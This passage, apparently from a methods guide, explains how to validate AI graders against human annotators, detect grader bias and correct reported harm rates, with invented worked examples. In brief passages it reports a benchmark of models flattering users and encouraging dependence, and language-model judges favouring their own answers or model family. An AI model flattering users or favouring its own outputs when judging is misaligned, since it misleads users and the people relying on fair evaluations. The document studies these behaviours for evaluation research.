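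The Latine raters had the highest alpha of any group, 0.25, and therefore the smallest margin. Their higher agreement may partly reflect the quality of the ratings. The analysis used all 123 raters, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded from their own analysis for poor work, and the group sizes show that none of those 19 were Latine. Repeating the test with the other 104 raters would show whether the difference persists.

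### When more agreement is a fault

If a team wants its labels to show how much people disagree, a grader that makes the panel more consistent is a problem because it hides some of that disagreement. The equivalence version of AltRA-Test therefore fails a grader that moves alpha by more than the margin in either direction.

An earlier procedure, the Statistical Turing Test, has the same aim. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the test replaces each annotator's full set of labels in turn with the grader's and checks whether the panel's alpha stays about the same. It sets the margin for this comparison from the difference in alpha between two groups of people who labelled the same items, so it needs at least four annotators who all labelled every item.

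Showing that two things are nearly equal takes much more data than showing that one is not much worse. In simulations with a slightly wider margin of 12.5% of human disagreement, a grader exactly as accurate as the people passed the equivalence version only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A failure on a small sample therefore gives almost no information about the grader.

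Even a pass doesn't show that the grader reproduces the split of opinion on each reply. A grader that gives one label per reply can't express a split of 60 to 40. The team could instead run the scanner many times on each reply, or ask it for a probability, and compare the result with the share of annotators who flagged the reply. One measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a yes/no label, if a share *p* of people and a share *q* of the scanner's answers are "yes", it is

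p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero if the shares are equal. When 60% of people flag a reply, a scanner that flags it 55% of the time has a divergence of 0.005, and one that flags it 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.31. Both scanners match the majority label, so a comparison with the majority would rate them equally. The team needs many annotators per reply to estimate *p* well.

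### Replies with more than one reasonable label

All of these comparisons use forced choices, which require annotators to pick one answer even if they find several reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choices with response sets, in which annotators mark every answer they find reasonable, and show that forced choices can lead a team to choose the wrong grader.

Suppose there are 100 replies, some of them borderline. On the borderline replies, 40% of people consider only "not harmful" reasonable, and 60% consider both answers reasonable. When everyone has to choose one answer, a quarter of that 60% choose "harmful", which is 15% of all the people.

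| Kind of reply | Number | Call it harmful when forced to choose | Consider "harmful" a reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Borderline | 30 | 15% | 60% |
| Clearly harmless | 50 | 0% | 0% |

Scanner X flags the 20 clearly harmful replies and nothing else. Scanner Y flags those 20, 27 of the borderline replies and three harmless ones. X matches the majority of forced choices on all 100 replies, and Y matches it on 70. Suppose the team wants to block any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call harmful, which means blocking 50 replies. Y gets 94 of the 100 decisions right. X gets only 70 right because it lets all 30 borderline replies through, but a team that validated with forced choices would have picked X.

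The forced choices alone could not have revealed the problem. The same 15% would appear if 15% of people firmly considered the borderline replies harmful and everyone else firmly disagreed, and then X would be the better scanner by either method. Guerdan and colleagues express this in a formula:

forced-choice shares = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of people who would give each response set after careful thought, E describes how often they make mistakes, and F describes how they choose when several answers seem reasonable. A team needs to know E and F to recover θ from forced choices. The model also assumes that all raters make mistakes and choose in the same way, which is a considerable simplification, since some people may pick "harmful" whenever they are in doubt and others only when they are sure. The simplest remedy is to collect response sets for at least part of the sample.

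The usual way of validating graders can select a substantially worse one. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models on rating toxicity in the Civil Comments data. In an early version of their paper, the grader selected by the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for multiple reasonable answers. The difference on other tasks depends on how many items are ambiguous and how people resolve the ambiguity. The two methods would select the same grader if every item had one clear answer.

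### Matching the test to the decision

To decide whether a scanner can replace an annotator, the hypothetical team can use the Alternative Annotator Test if the same few people labelled most of the sample, or AltRA-Test if many people each labelled a small part of it. If the team wants the scanner to reproduce the range of opinion, it needs to know what share of people gave each answer, and a replacement test is unsuitable.

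To choose between two scanners, a team needs a score rather than a pass mark. With three annotators, the share of wins in the Alternative Annotator Test can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so two very different scanners may tie. Calderon and colleagues recommend leaving out each annotator in turn, measuring how often the scanner fits the others at least as well as the person left out, and averaging the results. In the example with A, B and C, that average is 90%. For AltRA-Test, the score is the average alpha of the mixed panels. Either score can be compared only between scanners tested on the same items and annotators. If the scanner will block replies, the team should instead choose the one whose decisions most often match the panel's at the cutoff the filter will use.

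A team that only wants to rank AI systems may be tempted to check its grader by switching to another one. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 26 models flatter users, claim human feelings or encourage dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies on 3,147 checks. When GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96.

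This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but a rank correlation ignores the size of the rates. Grok-3 violated 67.3% of the checks and Grok-4.7 violated 13.8%. A judge that flagged half as many replies from every model would report 33.7% and 6.9% without changing the ranking. Three language models can also make the same judgements about flattery when most people would disagree, which is why Huang and colleagues separately compared their judge with human labels. Opus 4.6 had also helped to select the checks. A behaviour became a check for a message only if Opus 4.6 had found it in at least one of three older models' replies to that message. Any violations it missed at that stage never became checks, so changing the judge afterwards could not reveal them.

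## Finding grader bias and correcting the reported result

A grader that makes most of its mistakes on a single model can reverse a ranking of models, even if it agrees with people about nearly every reply. In this invented comparison, two models each produce 1,000 replies:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, by the reference labels | 100 (10%) | 120 (12%) |
| Harmful replies the grader misses | 2 | 10 |
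| Harmless replies the grader flags | 52 | 10 |
| Replies the grader flags in total | 150 (15%) | 120 (12%) |
| Agreement with the reference labels | 94.6% | 98.0% |

The grader agrees with the reference labels on 96.3% of all replies, but it makes the safer model look worse. This could happen even if the grader agreed with the reference equally often on both models. If it made 50 mistakes on each, all false alarms for A and all misses for B, it would agree with the reference on 95% of each model's replies but report harm rates of 15% for A and 7% for B.

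More data would not help, because this error is bias, which shifts the result in the same direction every time. A larger sample reduces only random error, which makes the result too high in some samples and too low in others. The hypothetical team's harm scanner flags 12% of its 2,000 transcripts, but the human labels suggest that 13.4% are harmful. A 95% interval based only on the scanner's labels runs from 10.6% to 13.4%. With 20,000 transcripts, it would narrow to between 11.5% and 12.5% and exclude the better estimate of 13.4%.

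### Comparing errors between groups

To look for bias, the team splits its validation set by tested model, output length, language and topic, then compares two error rates across the parts, the share of harmless replies the scanner flags and the share of harmful replies it misses. The overall share of flagged replies can differ without bias, since one model may really produce more harm. Precision can mislead in the same way, because it falls wherever harm is rarer.

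Suppose half of the team's flagged transcripts and half of its unflagged ones are long. The scanner made 30 false alarms in the sample, 22 on long transcripts and eight on short ones. After weighting, it flags about 5.0% of the harmless long transcripts and 1.9% of the harmless short ones. If length made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one sample in 60, which is suggestive. But a team that compares a dozen features will probably find an uneven split by luck, so it should confirm the pattern on new labels. The nine misses are too few to compare this way.

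Topic can bias a grader as much as length can, as with the moderation classifier that flagged refusals of requests about bombs. If the comparison is between languages, the annotators must read each language well, or their mistakes will look like the scanner's.

### Preference for long outputs

Language-model judges have often favoured longer answers, as people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, measured a length preference of 17.3% in language-model judges and 12.9% in human judges. If human preference is the standard, only the difference of 4.4 percentage points counts as bias.

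A judge may prefer a longer answer because it is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two tests to separate this from a bias towards length. One compares an answer with an expanded version that is no better, and the other compares a complete answer with a truncated version. Three of the five judges favoured the expanded answers, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. A Claude model slightly favoured the original (−0.12). It also chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time, so it could recognise missing content without rewarding length.

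*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found much less bias. All 21 judges scored below 0.011 for length bias on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 17 scored below 0.005. The paper suggests that the problem has shrunk over two generations of models, but notes that it used only one rubric and one measure of length. The two papers also measure different things, so a judge that shows almost no length bias on ordinary answers might still reward deliberate padding.

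A grader's preference for longer answers does not always change how models rank. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equal, and every judge tended to pick the longer one. The ranking of the models still correlated with the human ranking at above 0.9, because only about 20% of the pairs were ties and no model benefited more than the others. If one model writes much longer answers than the others, the same preference will favour it.

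### Preference for related models

A judge that gives its own answers higher scores may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference score for quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for quality in a regression. It found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The self-bias was about as large as the 0.02-point score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could decide a close comparison.

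The direction of this bias varies in other measurements too. *UDA* (2025) compared judges with one another on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and found self-preference ranging from −38% to +90%. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave a smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8% higher than the other judges did, and a Llama judge favored a Llama model by 2.6%. A Qwen judge gave a Qwen model a win rate 2.8% lower than the other judges did. Both studies use other language models as the standard, so they can identify an unusual judge but can't establish which judge is right.

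Using a judge that is not one of the tested models only partly solves the problem of grader bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges that score the outputs of related models but never their own, and cites work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. The team has to measure its own scanner's errors on the models it tests, because it can't assume that the scanner favours its own model family or correct for a typical amount of favouritism.

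### Separating a severe annotator from a biased grader

Splitting the errors by one feature at a time is confusing when several features vary together, or when some annotators are stricter than others. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit one regression to the scores of all the human and automated graders. For yes/no labels, a simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + task + model + grader + (grader × model)

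Here p is the probability that a certain grader flags a certain reply, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. Each term on the right is a number that the regression estimates:

- μ is the baseline, for one chosen annotator, one chosen model and an average task.
- The task term is higher for tasks on which all the graders flag more replies.
- The model term is higher for a model whose replies all the graders flag more often.
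- The grader term measures severity, and applies equally to every model.
- The last term measures how much more or less a grader flags one model than its general severity would predict. This is where favouritism appears.

Take annotator B and model X as the baseline. The invented table gives each grader's probability of flagging a reply on an average task.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator B | 20% | 30% |
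| Annotator A | 33% | 46% |
| Scanner | 20% | 18% |

The scanner is the biased grader, even though annotator A's average flag rate (40%) is further from B's (25%) than the scanner's (19%) is. A's odds of flagging are twice B's on both models, so A has a grader term of ln 2, or 0.69, and no grader × model term. A is more severe than B but ranks the models the same way. The scanner's odds equal B's on model X but are half of B's on model Y, so its grader term is zero and its grader × model term for Y is −0.69. This bias reverses the scanner's ranking of the two models.

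In one of the paper's worked cases, two models answer four questions 25 times each, and human and automated graders score every answer from 1 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which suggests severe disagreement, but the regression shows that the human graders gave higher scores throughout and that no grader treated any question very differently from the others. When Dubois and colleagues removed the effect of each grader's severity and simulated the scores again, alpha rose substantially. A team that looked only at alpha might have discarded a grader whose scores only needed to be shifted up or down.

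The paper uses only simulated data, so it shows how to interpret such a regression but not how common these patterns are. Adding output length to the regression, with a separate slope for each grader, would show whether length affects a scanner's scores more than it affects people's. The method needs several graders to score the same outputs, and it measures the scanner's bias only relative to the human annotators, so if they favour model X, a fair scanner will appear to favour Y.

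### Correcting a rate with known error rates

If the team knows the scanner's recall and specificity, it can work backwards from the share of flagged replies to the share of harmful ones. Let θ be the true rate, r the recall and s the specificity. The scanner flags a share r of the harmful replies and a share 1 − s of the harmless ones, so

observed rate = θr + (1 − θ)(1 − s) = θ(r + s − 1) + (1 − s)

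Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (observed rate + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

From its weighted sample, the team estimated a recall of 67.2% and a specificity of 96.5%. The scanner flagged 12% of the first model's transcripts, so the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.9654 − 1) / (0.6716 + 0.9654 − 1) = 0.0854 / 0.6370, or 13.4%. This repeats the earlier estimate of 268 harmful transcripts in 2,000 because it uses the same labels. The formula is more useful for a second model that has no human labels. If the scanner flags 8% of that model's transcripts and its error rates carry over, the corrected rate is 0.0454 / 0.6370, or 7.1%.

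The correction raises one rate and lowers the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + (1 − r)), and too low when it is above. For the harm scanner, that threshold is 9.5%. When harm is rarer than that, the raw rate is too high because false alarms outnumber misses.

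### Why error rates may not carry over

The second model may hide harmful code in ordinary files, where the scanner finds it less often. If the scanner's recall on this model is only 50%, the true rate is 9.7% instead of 7.1%. Or the model may discuss dangerous topics at length while refusing, which triggers more false alarms. If specificity falls from 96.5% to 95%, the true rate is 4.8%. Small changes in specificity matter because nearly all the replies are harmless.

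Using the same error rates for both models also can't correct a reversed ranking. The corrected difference is the observed difference divided by r + s − 1, known as Youden's J. If J is positive, it is below 1 for any imperfect grader, so the correction enlarges the observed difference without changing its direction. In the first table of this section, pooling the error rates of models A and B would increase the false gap from 3 points to 3.3.

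Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. On biology, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the labels from one judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that apparent gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

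Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. This check would have exposed the biology problem in advance. But on mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the shared correction still produced a gap of 8.9 points between two models whose accuracy differed by 0.3. A check based on a small sample can easily miss a difference large enough to matter in a close comparison.

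### What the validation set adds to the interval

Even if the error rates do carry over, the team knows them only from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ²r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled positives and negatives. The first term shrinks as the grader labels more outputs, but the other two shrink only if people label more.

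The formula assumes a simple random sample, like the one used to check the team's program scanner. In that sample, the scanner had a recall of 90% on 60 working programs and a specificity of 80% on 40 failing ones. If it passes 65% of all 2,000 programs, the corrected pass rate is (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 64.3%, plus or minus 9.9 points. The scanner's 2,000 labels contribute less than a tenth of the variance.

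That margin is slightly worse than the 9.6 points the team would get from the 100 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues find that the grader must be accurate for the correction to beat human labels alone, especially if the true rate is near 0% or 100%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

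The correction removes bias. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity, intervals based on its raw labels almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, they used a random 10% of the human votes to correct GPT-4.1-mini's win rates for six models. Over 100 such splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

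The harm scanner's stratified sample needs a different calculation, but the effect is similar. The second model's raw rate of 8% has an interval from 6.8% to 9.2%. Once the team allows for uncertainty in the scanner's error rates, the corrected rate of 7.1% has an interval from roughly 4.6% to 10%. This wider interval still assumes that the scanner's error rates are the same for both models.

### Prediction-powered inference

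If people have labelled a random sample of the outputs being reported on, the team can correct the rate without estimating recall or specificity. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, takes the grader's average over all outputs and adds the average difference between the human and grader labels on the labelled ones:

estimate = grader's average on all outputs + average of (human label − grader label)

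The program scanner passes 65% of the 2,000 programs. Among the 100 labelled programs, the scanner passed 62 and the annotator passed 60. Subtracting this 2-point difference from 65% gives a corrected estimate of 63%. This estimate has a smaller margin of error than one based on the human labels alone, because the annotator and the scanner usually agree, so the difference between their labels varies less than the labels themselves.

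A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the grader:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on all outputs − grader's average on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so a useless grader gets a weight near zero. In this example, the best λ is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 0.60 + 0.68 × (0.65 − 0.62), or 62.0%.

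| Method | Pass rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner's labels alone | 65.0% | 2.1, ignoring the scanner's mistakes |
| 100 human labels alone | 60.0% | 9.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 64.3% | 9.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 63.0% | 7.6 |
| PPI++ | 62.0% | 7.0 |

PPI++ gives the team about the same precision as 190 human labels would, but the human labels must come from the same mix of outputs as the reported result. The difference between the human and scanner rates depends on how common harm is, so it can change even when the harm scanner's behaviour does not. On the first model, the scanner's rate was 1.4 points too low. Adding 1.4 points to the second model's scanner rate of 8% gives 9.4%, but if the scanner's recall and specificity are unchanged, the true rate is 7.1%.

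Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains unbiased when only the share of positives changes. Fiedler's results show that judges can behave very differently from one model to the next, which is a reason not to rely on that condition. If the team can label outputs from every model, PPI++ is therefore usually the better method. In the biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Gemma was in fact ahead, but its true lead of 4.8 points is just outside the interval. On mathematics, PPI++ correctly found no clear difference.

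Most uses of the method in AI evaluation also assume that items were chosen for labelling without regard to earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes this assumption and develops a version for rankings that allows the choice to depend on earlier results. A team needs such a version if it keeps labelling wherever two models look close.

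### Showing that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes the team only has to show that failures are rarer than some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It starts by assuming that the true failure rate is at the limit, α, and calculates what share of outputs the grader would then flag:

L = f + (r − f)α

Here r is the share of failures the grader flags and f is the share of good outputs it flags by mistake. The model passes if the grader flags less than

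L − 1.645 × √(L(1 − L)/n + α²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are now the numbers of labelled failures and good outputs. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model that is at the limit to about 5%.

Suppose the team wants to show that fewer than half of the programs fail. The scanner flags 80% of failing programs and 10% of working ones, so if exactly half failed, it would flag 45%. To allow for uncertainty in those error rates, the team sets the cutoff lower, at 38.6%. The scanner flagged 35% of the 2,000 programs, so the claim holds. If the team had treated the error rates as exact, the cutoff would have been 43.2%, and a model with 40% of its programs flagged would have passed without enough evidence.

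Feng and colleagues tried the test on collections of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies. It kept wrongful passes near 5%, and with a good judge it recognised safe models more often than a test using only human labels. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Neither method did as well as a version of the test given the judge's exact error rates, which shows how much is lost by estimating them from a small sample. Feng and colleagues argue that their test is still useful because it shows which kind of mistake limits the result. The 5% is approximate, and they warn it may be unreliable with very few labels or very rare failures, which is a serious limitation for a team studying harm. They also require teams to choose the judge using separate data.

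### What no correction repairs

All of these methods move the grader's rate towards the rate the annotators would have reported. If the annotators overlook tracking apps that could help a stalker, the correction will leave those apps out of the rate and lower the rate of any scanner that flags them. Readers cannot detect this error from the interval. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the human labels becomes part of the certificate.

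The same happens when a team reduces a contested criterion to one label. In the earlier forced-choice example, correcting scanner Y against the majority label would change an accurate harm rate of 50% to 20%. Guerdan and colleagues raise this objection to prediction-powered inference in particular, because it treats each item's human label as the truth.

A team using prediction-powered inference can avoid part of the problem by setting each reply's human value to the share of annotators who flagged it, instead of a single label.

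### What to report and when to check again

Readers need enough detail to judge both the human labels and the grader. The team's entry for its first model could look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The full question, rules and examples, with a version number |
| Sampling | 120 of 240 flagged and 180 of 1,760 unflagged transcripts, drawn at random and weighted |
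| Annotators | Five for each transcript, how the team recruited them, what it hid from them, and the rule for combining their labels |
| Agreement among annotators | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52 (0.44 to 0.60) |
| Scanner | Model version, prompt and threshold |
| Scanner's errors | Recall 67% (53% to 79%), precision 75% (67% to 82%), specificity 96.5% (95.5% to 97.5%) |
| Result | 12.0% flagged; 13.4% harmful after correction (11% to 17%) |

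A report should give the annotators' agreement alongside the scanner's errors, because it shows how well a person would have done. Fiedler adds that the report should name the correction method and explain what the intervals cover. The 11% to 17% interval above covers uncertainty from the choice of transcripts to label, but not from how the model would behave on other tasks. If the report compares models, it should give the scanner's errors for each one and state whether the correction used shared or separate error rates. When those figures look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most favourable answer.

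A new grader model or prompt needs a new check, but the team can reuse transcripts it has already labelled, provided it did not use them to make the change. Companies sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so it is worth rerunning the grader on a fixed set of labelled transcripts before each evaluation.

The team needs new labels when it tests a new model or task, because it can't tell from the old ones how the scanner handles the new outputs. It can start by labeling a small random sample of both flagged and unflagged outputs. If the scanner's errors look very different from those in the earlier validation, the team needs a full validation set for the new model or task. If they look similar, the small sample still leaves a wide margin of error, and the team should be cautious about any difference between models that falls within it.
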